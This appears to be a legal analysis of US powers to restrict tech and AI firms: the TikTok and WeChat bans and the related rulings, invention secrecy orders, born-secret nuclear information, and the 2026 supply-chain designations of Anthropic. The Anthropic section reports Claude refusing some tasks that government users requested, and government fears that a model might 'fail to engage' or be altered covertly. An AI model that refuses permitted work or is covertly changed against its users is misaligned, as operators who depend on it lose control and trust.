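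Wilbur Ross, then Secretary of Commerce, had to choose which transactions to forbid. His lists of 18 September barred app stores from distributing or updating the apps, and barred companies from providing the hosting and network services that kept them running in the United States. Users could still legally open the apps, but Ross said WeChat would be shut down "for all practical purposes".

On 14 August Trump had also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations. He used section 721 of the DPA, the foreign-investment law that CFIUS administers, because ByteDance had bought the app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. CFIUS extended the November deadline twice, to 4 December. ByteDance challenged the order, but the two sides put the case on hold while they negotiated, so no court ruled on it. Section 721 requires no declared emergency and lacks IEEPA's exceptions for communications,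 but officials could not use it against an AI lab that has no foreign investors.

### The four injunctions

All four rulings against the bans were preliminary injunctions, which suspend a government action while a lawsuit continues.

WeChat's users won the first injunction on 19 September 2020, the day before the ban was due to start. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the ban nationwide, finding that the users had raised "serious questions" under the First Amendment. Many Chinese speakers had no substitute for WeChat, because China blocks WhatsApp and other Western apps and many of the users knew little English. Beeler thought the ban might be unconstitutional even if it did not target what people said. The government had shown a significant security interest but little evidence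 that a total ban would serve it, and it could have tried something narrower, such as barring WeChat from government devices.

Beeler was not persuaded that the users would probably win on IEEPA's exception for personal communications. The government then asked her to suspend the injunction during its appeal. It gave her more evidence about national security, according to *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO* (Goldman, 2020), but she refused the request.

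TikTok itself sued in Washington. Ross had postponed its removal from app stores by a week, to 27 September. *TikTok Wins Round One* (Chesney, 2020) attributes the delay to a proposed deal with Oracle and Walmart, for which enthusiasm then waned. Hours before the new deadline, Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the removal in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), relying on both of IEEPA's exceptions. He found that the videos resembled the films, photographs and news feeds that the statute lists as informational materials, and that many comments and private messages were personal communications that transferred nothing of value. The government argued that it was regulating only dealings between businesses, but the exceptions also forbid regulating protected material "indirectly".

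Three TikTok creators won the next case, *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all of Ross's prohibitions on TikTok nationwide, relying only on the exception for informational materials. The government warned that her reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone", and Beetlestone answered that Congress had created that zone itself when it wrote the exception. *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) takes its title from the government's phrase.

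On 7 December, Nichols extended his injunction to the remaining prohibitions, in the second *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He added a ground under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or badly reasoned. Ross had written in his memorandum that a complete sale would remove the danger, yet the ban would have taken effect on 12 November even if ByteDance had sold TikTok by then. Ross had not considered banning TikTok only if the sale failed. A lab could use this argument if Commerce banned its model under IEEPA without considering a fix the lab had offered, such as a new safety filter.

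The two TikTok judges disagreed about what counts as indirect regulation. Nichols looked at the government's stated goals. He suggested that officials might be able to close the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs alongside its newspapers, because news would not be their target, but could not use IEEPA to cut off the paper's ink or web hosting to stop its news. Beetlestone looked at the practical effect, regardless of the government's intent. Her test is more protective because officials can change their stated reasons for a ban more easily than its effects.

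Joe Biden revoked both IEEPA orders in June 2021, and the government dropped its appeals. The rulings therefore remain trial court opinions, which other courts may follow or reject.

### What changed when Congress acted

In April 2024 Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It names ByteDance and TikTok, and forbids app stores and hosting companies from supporting the app unless ByteDance completes a "qualified divestiture". The President decides whether a sale qualifies. The sale must end Chinese control of TikTok and rule out any operational relationship with ByteDance over the recommendation algorithm or data sharing. The deadline was 19 January 2025. The President could extend it once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to $5,000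 for each user it helped to reach the app.

IEEPA's exceptions limit only what the President can do under IEEPA. They did not restrict this new statute, so TikTok had to rely on the Constitution. In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the act even while assuming that it had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for laws that restrict speech.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the act affected speech enough to require First Amendment review. It then applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court found that keeping the data of 170 million Americans from a foreign adversary was enough to justify the act. It did not need to rely on the government's other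 argument, that China might secretly manipulate what users saw.

Beeler had tested the WeChat ban by the same standard and reached the opposite result, partly because the evidence and the remedy were different. In TikTok's case, Congress had held hearings and classified briefings, and officials had spent years negotiating safeguards with the company but judged them inadequate. The act also let the app continue under a new owner, an option the WeChat order did not offer. The justices were less willing than Beeler to ask whether a milder measure would be enough. They stressed that their decision was narrow and that a law aimed at another speaker would need its own analysis.

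TikTok went offline in the United States on the night of 18 January and returned the next day, after Trump promised to suspend the ban. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the act for 75 days. He issued four more such orders that year, without making the certification the act required for its single extension. Attorney General Pam Bondi also wrote to Apple, Google and other companies to say that they had broken no law and that the government was giving up any claims against them.

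The last order, in September 2025, declared that a proposed joint venture would be a qualified divestiture. The parties signed the deal in December, as NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025) reported, and completed it on 22 January 2026. menow.fr's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) gives stakes of 15 percent each for Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and 19.9 percent for ByteDance. ByteDance's stake is just under the act's limit, which treats an app as controlled by an adversary country if owners from that country hold at least 20 percent.

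Users kept the same app. Techdirt's *bytedance* page reports that by July 2026 government lawyers had concluded that a separate ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied. In October, according to menow.fr's summary, a Politico investigation found that TikTok's American staff still worked with ByteDance teams on new features and moderation through ByteDance's messaging system. The investigation found no evidence that Chinese authorities were getting American data or controlling recommendations. But if this much contact extends to the algorithm or user data, it is hard to reconcile with a rule against operational relationships. Kommersant, citing the American news site The Information, reported that TikTok representatives would answer questions from a House committee at a roundtable on 15 December 2026.

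### Whether AI services fit the IEEPA exceptions

The TikTok judges dealt with videos and messages that people made for each other. Only some parts of an AI service resemble these.

| Part of the service | Informational material? | Personal communication? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that anyone can download | Probably | No |
| Weights that the lab keeps private | Arguable | No |
| A model's answer to one customer | Uncertain | Probably not |
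| Messages or pictures that people share through the lab's app | Probably | Often |

The main obstacle to protecting a chatbot's answers under IEEPA's exception is a distinction that Beetlestone took from *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011). In that case the Third Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had marketed planning software to Iranian companies. The court held that the exception protects mass-produced materials but not those made to "the unique specifications of a particular purchaser". A chatbot's answer to a French company's question about its own accounts looks custom-made. A published weights file is more like a book or a film, because everyone who downloads it gets the same file. Private weights are a finished product too, but a lab that has never circulated them would have trouble claiming to protect a wide exchange of ideas.

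Nichols's reasoning would help a lab more. He criticized OFAC's exclusion of unfinished materials, because a ban on helping to create something can be an indirect way of suppressing it. He also focused on stated goals, so officials could weaken their case by explaining an order too candidly. An IEEPA order that cut off a lab's foreign customers because the model's answers taught people to hack would target information, whereas one that froze a foreign shareholder's dividends to deprive a hostile government of money would affect the answers only incidentally, if at all.

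A chat with a model does not fit well within the exception for personal communications. Nichols held that "anything of value" refers to what the participants transfer to each other, not to the benefit a platform gets from carrying their messages. That reading helped TikTok, which was a go-between. In a paid chat, the lab supplies the answers, so the customer is paying the other participant. A free chat avoids the payment problem, but a court would still have to decide whether an exchange with a machine is "personal".

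### How much foreign ownership mattered

Chinese ownership gave the government its legal basis at every stage, providing the property interest that IEEPA requires, the acquisition that CFIUS could review, and the danger that persuaded the Supreme Court to rule for the government. Nichols accepted that Chinese law can compel ByteDance to cooperate with intelligence agencies. But the 2020 bans failed because IEEPA's exceptions protect information and messages regardless of who owns the service that carries them.

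An American lab would have a stronger legal position than TikTok did. The California lab in the earlier example would not meet the 2024 act's definition of adversary control, because the act covers only China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Gulf fund's 5 percent stake is also too small. Congress could pass a law against an American lab, but *Garland* would give that law limited support. A law based on what a model tells its users would also look more like a restriction on the content of speech and might face strict scrutiny.

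The decision would be far more useful against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, since people type medical, legal and business secrets into chatbots. But the 2024 act might not cover a simple chatbot. Apart from TikTok and ByteDance's other apps, it applies only to services where users can see content that other users have posted. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so Americans could keep running copies on their own machines after a ban on its app.

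### Why users succeeded as plaintiffs

The users had First Amendment rights of their own, so Beeler did not have to decide what rights a Chinese company could claim. They could also describe specific harms. Elaine Peng, who ran a mental-health charity for Chinese speakers, had taught elderly clients to use WeChat and had a 420-member group there. She had found no practical way to move most of them to another app. In the Pennsylvania case, one creator earned $5,000 to $10,000 for each video she made for brands. The creators could not have recovered lost income from the government under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Beetlestone treated the loss as irreparable.

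An AI lab's customers could copy this approach, as Legion LegalTech tried to do after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Customers could claim a right to receive information, but their case would often be weaker than that of WeChat's users, because a company that loses Claude can usually switch to a rival model. Someone whose medical records or software depended on one model would have a stronger case.

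A court might also grant narrower relief in an AI case. Beetlestone had to protect all of TikTok because the creators needed their followers to stay on it. A chatbot works for one customer even if nobody else uses it, so a judge could restore access for the plaintiffs alone. The Supreme Court made that more likely in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which limits injunctions to what the plaintiffs need for complete relief.

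### What non-enforcement gave the President

Congress meant the 2024 act to force a sale by a fixed date, but Trump could use it to negotiate because he controlled both the penalties and the decision on whether a sale qualified. The penalty was $5,000 per user, so a company that supported the whole service, with its 170 million users, could in theory have owed $850 billion. Apple, Google and Oracle faced that risk even though they didn't own TikTok, and they kept supporting it because they trusted the President's assurances.

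Those assurances were weaker than a change in the law. A President cannot repeal a statute by promising not to enforce it, and the government normally has five years to seek civil penalties. A later administration could argue that Bondi had no power to give up claims under an act that was still in force. The companies therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with the White House even while it was protecting them. Outsiders could do little to challenge the decision not to enforce the act, because courts rarely order the executive to enforce a law against someone else.

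A similar arrangement for AI would probably put pressure on a lab through its cloud company. If a statute set heavy fines for hosting a prohibited model, a President could suspend the fines for a few months at a time and ask the lab for early access to new models or a change in its terms of use. Without the suspension, the cloud company might refuse to host the lab. The lab would have little to challenge in court because nobody would have issued it an order. The Commerce Department's dealings with Anthropic in June 2026 were an early example of this kind of exchange.

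The TikTok case also shows that the company can gain from the bargain. ByteDance kept its 19.9 percent stake and did a year of business that the act had forbidden. But the Chinese government controls exports of recommendation algorithms and could have blocked the deal, which gave ByteDance an advantage that an American lab would lack.

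## Keeping AI inventions secret

Foreign-trade law limits what a lab can share with foreigners. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes closest to letting officials stop a lab from explaining its methods to other Americans too, but it covers only inventions described in a patent application. Congress first let the Patent Office hold back patents in 1917, during the First World War, and the 1951 act extended this power into peacetime.

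### From the application to the order

The Patent Office screens every application for national security, using a list of sensitive technologies from the defense agencies. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), the government keeps the current list secret. The 1971 list, which has been released, included inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons. Officials blacked out nearly everything in the 2009 list except the group headings, so inventors can't check in advance whether the list covers an invention.

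If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publishing an application might harm national security, the Patent Office shows it to the Pentagon, the Energy Department and other agencies designated by the President. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order if, in the opinion of any of these agencies, disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that the Patent Office could do little more than point out that an invention had already been published. In fiscal 1979, the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to defense agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them on applications that already had classification markings when they arrived.

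The order forbids the applicant to disclose the invention or seek a patent abroad without permission. The two-year prison term and $10,000 fine apply only to willful disclosure. The Patent Office can also declare the invention abandoned, in which case the applicant loses the patent and any claim for compensation. Even without an order, an inventor needs a license to file abroad within six months of filing in the United States, which gives the agencies time to decide whether an order is needed.

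The Patent Office keeps examining the application but won't grant a patent until the secrecy order ends. The applicant can petition to have the order lifted or changed, and the Patent Office forwards the petition to the defense agency. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) estimates that applicants will file about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to change one or allow a disclosure. An applicant who loses can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order ended before the Secretary decided.

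An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times. In wartime, an order continues until a year after hostilities end, and during a national emergency, until six months after the emergency ends. Harry Truman's emergency declaration of December 1950 kept some orders in force without review until March 1979.

Dozens of national emergencies are in force, so a literal reading of the law would exempt every current secrecy order from annual renewal. The Patent Office still renews the orders each year, probably because a declaration activates only the provisions that the President names. The House Committee on Government Operations seems to have read the law the same way, since it described 1980 as the first full year without an emergency extension even though Jimmy Carter's emergency over Iran was in force throughout. A President who wanted to avoid annual reviews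 of secrecy orders on AI could try naming the secrecy provision in a new declaration.

### The types of order and the yearly figures

The Patent Office issues three types of order:

- **Type 1** mainly prevents unlawful exports. It lets the applicant disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes within the United States and file for patents in certain countries.
- **Type 2** covers applications that contain classified information, which the applicant must protect like any other classified material.
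- **Type 3**, the general order, covers everything else, including orders requested by agencies outside the Pentagon. The applicant needs permission for any new disclosure.

Most secrecy orders cover inventions the government made or funded. Officials call the rest "John Doe" orders because they apply to private inventors. The table's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office data.

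| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 figures come from less authoritative sources. The total and the number of John Doe orders come from a video on patent law, *Your patent sucks*, and the numbers of new and rescinded orders come from a web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*. But the figures are consistent with the official total for 2024, since 6,471 plus 102 new orders minus 30 rescinded orders equals the 2025 total of 6,543.

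Nestor calculates that private inventors received an average of 15 secrecy orders a year from 2020 to 2024, or less than 0.003 percent of patent applications. A lab with no government funding is therefore unlikely to receive one during routine screening, but these averages are a poor guide to what would happen if officials decided to look for AI patent applications.

No secrecy order on an AI invention is publicly known. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the published figures do not separate orders by technology. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders don't know how far invention secrecy extends. A secrecy order would more likely cover an AI system that a contractor built for the Navy than a commercial chatbot.

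### How orders and claims have ended

Two of the best-known orders concerned encryption. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a device to protect computer data, and the university's research foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 he received a secrecy order requested by the NSA. His chancellor protested, newspapers across the country reported the story, and on 15 June Davida received a one-paragraph notice lifting the order. The NSA's director said that if Davida had chosen to publish in an academic journal, there would have been no order.

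The NSA also requested an order that year on a voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai. Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes a declassified agency history showing that two NSA directorates thought the device should not be classified. One official noted that many similar systems were already public. The director, Admiral Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security", according to Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The inventors went to the press, and the agency dropped the order months later. In both cases, publicity seems to have worked better than the appeal process.

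An inventor can claim compensation for damage from a secrecy order and for the government's use of the invention. The inventor can file the claim once the Patent Office says that only the order is preventing a patent. If the agency and the inventor can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. The inventor can also wait until the patent issues and then sue directly in the Court of Federal Claims.

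Inventors struggle to prove a loss from sales that never took place. Alton Hornback applied for a patent on a missile guidance system in 1986 and received a secrecy order the next year. The Air Force rejected his claim for compensation, and he lost in court because he could not show any damage. The courts also held that he could not bring a separate Fifth Amendment claim for the secrecy order, because the Act's compensation procedure was his only remedy (*Alton B. Hornback v. United States*). The government lifted the order in 1999, and he got his patent in 2000. Another inventor lost for similar reasons in the Court of Federal Claims in *Linick v. USA* (2012).

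Some inventors do get paid. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, settled with the Air Force for $63,000 in December 2015. The largest awards have gone to big companies whose inventions the government used. The military paid International Telephone and Telegraph $1 million in 1961, plus license fees, over a radar invention, but much of that was for using the invention rather than keeping it secret.

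The Damnjanovics also argued that the order had violated the First Amendment. A secrecy order is a prior restraint, a restriction that forbids speech in advance, and courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. But the Air Force had already lifted the order, and the judge held that the couple could no longer challenge it. An inventor whose order is still in force avoids this problem, but the government can ask the court to exclude evidence or dismiss the case to protect state secrets. Nestor proposes letting inventors challenge an order even after it ends. For now, the government can avoid a ruling by lifting the order, although this gives the inventor most of what they sued for.

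### A secrecy order on a training method

Suppose a lab invents a training method that halves the computing power a model needs. When it files a patent application on 1 March, 60 of its employees and 10 engineers at its cloud company already know the method. On 1 July the Patent Office issues a Type 3 order.

The order might not stop those 70 people from discussing the method with each other. David Pelton Moore, who received a secrecy order on an explosive in 1956, told Congress that it barred him from disclosing his invention to people who had not known of it before the order. Under the same terms, the lab's existing team could continue its work. But the lab would need permission to teach the method to a new researcher, and the cloud company would need permission to share it with a new engineer.

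Under the Patent Office's examining manual, a lab must disclose the secrecy order and the penalties to any US citizen in the country who knows the method. If a foreign national knows the method, the lab must report this to the Patent Office and must not tell that person about the order. A foreign researcher might then describe the method at a conference without committing a crime, since the criminal penalty applies only to people who know of the order.

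The Act restricts only disclosure, so the lab could keep training models with the method and selling access to them, as long as customers could not learn the method from the service. The order would not cover the resulting weights unless releasing them would reveal the invention. It also would not bind a rival that discovered the same method independently.

The lab could not escape the order by withdrawing its application. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the Patent Office's position is that an order still covers the invention after the applicant abandons the application. The committee thought this raised serious due process questions. The order would also harm the lab's foreign patent rights. An inventor usually has 12 months from the first filing to file in other countries and keep the original filing date. If the order lasted a full year, until 1 July, the lab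 would have missed that deadline by four months.

A lab can avoid the Act altogether by not applying for a patent, since the Act gives officials no power to make it file. Labs generally keep their weights, training data and most valuable methods as trade secrets. The America First Policy Institute warns of an "undisclosed-models loophole" that could let labs keep powerful new models secret from officials as well as competitors.

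A lab that wants both publicity and a patent can publish first, because US law gives inventors a year after publication to file. Many other countries are stricter. Google, for example, published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017 and also patented it. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, whose relevant provisions took effect in 2013, weakened invention secrecy by widening the exceptions for early disclosure. That seems right for inventions first used or sold abroad, but the one-year allowance for published papers is older than the 2013 change, so published AI research already posed this problem.

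### Classifying private research

The President's classification system does not depend on patent applications. Under Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. "Control" means the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. A lab's privately funded research normally doesn't qualify, even if it is dangerous.

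An earlier order, signed by President Carter in 1978, stated the limit more directly. Officials could classify private research only if it contained classified information that the researcher had been given access to, or if the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The order did not affect the Invention Secrecy Act, so the government could still impose a secrecy order on an invention it could not classify.

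Officials can use contracts to get around the ownership requirement. If the Pentagon pays a lab to develop a model for intelligence analysis, officials can classify the results because the lab produced them for the government. The lab's commercial model would not become classified merely because the Pentagon bought a copy.

The voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 uses classified benchmarks, so it could also bring classified information into a lab. If officials told the lab's cleared staff which classified test its model had failed, those employees would have to keep the details secret. But the government would have classified only its own test, and the lab could still publish research that did not draw on it. It would be harder to decide what the lab could publish if researchers used the test results to design a new safeguard, since a paper explaining the safeguard might reveal what the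 test had found.

### Nuclear information and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats certain information about nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for energy as secret from the moment anyone creates it, regardless of who owns it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Disclosing it is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

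In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the danger came from putting the concepts together for the first time. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March, even though the Supreme Court had refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court had ruled on the injunction. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

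Zhang and Henderson apply this reasoning to AI in *AI “Born Secret”?*. A model that assembled public facts into a working bomb design might disclose restricted information, just as Morland's article did. They suggest that if a lab released weights containing that information, the weights might be born secret, because the public could retrieve the information and the lab could not reliably stop them. If the lab kept the weights and filtered the model's answers, perhaps only an answer that disclosed the information would be restricted.

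Zhang and Henderson also think there is a high chance that courts would find a disclosure through a model unlawful, which seems too confident. Warren's decision was preliminary and does not bind other courts. *The Progressive* also knew what its article contained, whereas a lab may not know that its model can produce a bomb design. The government would have a stronger case if the lab had found the problem in testing and released the weights anyway. A lab's public warnings about nuclear risks could also help show that it had reason to expect harm.

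Even then, the Atomic Energy Act would not help officials worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also would not cover a general training method, because a method that makes every model more capable is not information about nuclear weapons.

### Source code as speech

The encryption export cases of the 1990s bear on whether the government could keep AI research secret by requiring a license to share it. Officials treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a license to export it. Phil Karn, an engineer, got permission to export a book containing encryption source code but not a disk with the same code. In 1996 a federal district court in Washington rejected his First Amendment challenge, holding that the rules were aimed at what the code could do rather than at the ideas it expressed.

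Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption program, had more success in court. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that his source code was speech, because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The Commerce Department relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the full court never ruled. Later that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the license requirement was lawful.

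These cases help a lab most if it wants to publish a paper on a training method or the code that carries it out, since researchers read both to understand the idea. They help less with weights, because a person can learn little by reading a trillion numbers. A court would be more likely to treat a file of weights as a working machine, as the Washington court treated Karn's disk. A lab could answer that researchers study weights to learn how models work, but it would be asking a court to go further than *Bernstein* or *Junger* did.

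## Excluding a company from federal business

Secrecy and export laws restrict what a lab may share, no matter who its customers are. Procurement law covers only what the government buys and what its contractors use for government work, but it gives officials a way to punish a lab that refuses a demand. The procurement powers are not emergency statutes, so the President doesn't have to declare an emergency to use them, and a lapse of the Defense Production Act would not affect them. They also work without the company's cooperation. When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop its two limits on the military use of Claude, the Pentagon gave up on compelling the company and excluded it instead.

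### The powers and their limits

Two statutes let officials exclude a technology supplier as a supply-chain risk. Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2010 because it feared that enemies could slip malicious components into military systems through a globalized IT industry. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives similar powers to other agencies. An agency can also end a contract under a standard clause that lets it terminate for its own convenience.

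| Power | Required finding | Notice to the company | Reach | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply-chain risk, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | None, but congressional committees must get an explanation | The Pentagon's national security systems, including subcontracts for them | Federal courts, unless the Pentagon limits disclosure of its reasons |
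| FASCSA, order by one agency (41 U.S.C. 4713) | Much the same, plus an urgent national security interest if the agency acts before giving notice | 30 days to respond, which can come afterwards in an urgent case | That agency's systems, and contractors' work for it | D.C. Circuit |
| FASCSA, order through an interagency council | A supply-chain risk that justifies exclusion | 30 days to respond | Potentially all federal contracts, if Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence each issue an order | D.C. Circuit |
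| Termination for convenience | Ending the contract is in the government's interest | Written notice, with no hearing first | One contract | A claim to the contracting officer, then a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims |

Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that section 3252's bar on review doesn't protect an order that exceeds the statute, and that courts would still hear constitutional claims.

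Termination is the easiest of these powers to use. The agency pays for completed work and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit the company expected from the rest of the contract. But the Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speech.

An agency can also debar a company from federal contracts in general. It must normally give the company notice and a chance to respond, and the rules forbid using debarment as punishment.

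Officials had hardly used the two exclusion statutes before 2026. Endrias and Rozenshtein found one publicly reported case, a September 2025 FASCSA order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. The order covered only intelligence contracts.

### From two social media posts to two designations

On 27 February, Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Neither exclusion statute lets a President do that by himself, but agencies obeyed. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform for federal staff, the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders.

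In his post that day, Pete Hegseth also tried to restrict Anthropic's private business. He wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, a restriction known as a secondary boycott. Amazon and Google are Pentagon contractors and also supply Anthropic's computing power, so the post, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from the computers that run Claude. By contrast, Congress passed a law in 2018 to stop government contractors from using equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company.

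The formal designations followed on 3 March, one under each statute. Both rested on Hegseth's finding that Claude posed a supply-chain risk to Pentagon systems. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the FASCSA determination also included a finding of an urgent national security interest, which let the Pentagon act before hearing from the company. Two days later, the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the prohibition into defense contracts.

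The designations were much narrower than Hegseth's post. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude to write targeting software for the Pentagon, design an airliner and run its payroll. Under the FASCSA designation, the Pentagon can make it stop using Claude for the targeting software but not for the airliner. Payroll is less clear, because the contract clauses restrict use "as part of the performance of the contract", and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says administrative functions will need case-by-case assessment. Hegseth's post would have banned all three uses and also barred the company from selling aircraft to Anthropic.

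### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It challenged the FASCSA order in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review such an order. It challenged everything else in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both posts and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

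On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Lin held that the company did not fit section 3252, which defines supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as covering hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

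The government had also narrowed its claims about the danger during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic then showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A week later, Michael wrote only about the risk from new versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left its claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

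The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Its rules require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page assessment. Hegseth told Congress in letters that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he did not discuss any. The Pentagon could correct these mistakes by taking more care, but Lin's reading of "adversary" would be harder to overcome.

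She found that the Pentagon had violated the Constitution in two ways. It had denied Anthropic due process by imposing sanctions without first giving it a chance to respond, and it had retaliated against protected speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the record did not mention a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public.

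The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the sanctions came only after it refused a contract term. This argument is serious, but Lin found that it conflicted with the government's claim that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model even after accepting the Pentagon's terms. If that risk remained after Anthropic accepted the terms, its refusal could not have been the whole reason for the designation.

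Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's boycott. Lin also held that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully when they cut off Anthropic on the President's instruction. But she rejected the broader claim that Trump's instruction violated the separation of powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked the power to give it. A future President might therefore be able to order agencies to drop a lab's products if he avoided retaliation and gave the company a fair process. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts.

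### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation during the lawsuit. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court heard argument on 19 May and upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

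FASCSA's wording helped the government. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. In his view, Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks.

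Katsas's opinion also best explains why a military buyer might worry. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a critical defense system might "fail to engage". A commander cannot renegotiate a contract during an attack. Claude had already refused some tasks that government users requested, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticizes Lin's decision on similar grounds, arguing that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations that depend on it.

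Anthropic had answers to the factual points. It had helped resolve the refusals, and no one in the California case disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. The Pentagon's tests of each new version should also catch most changes, though they can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare conditions.

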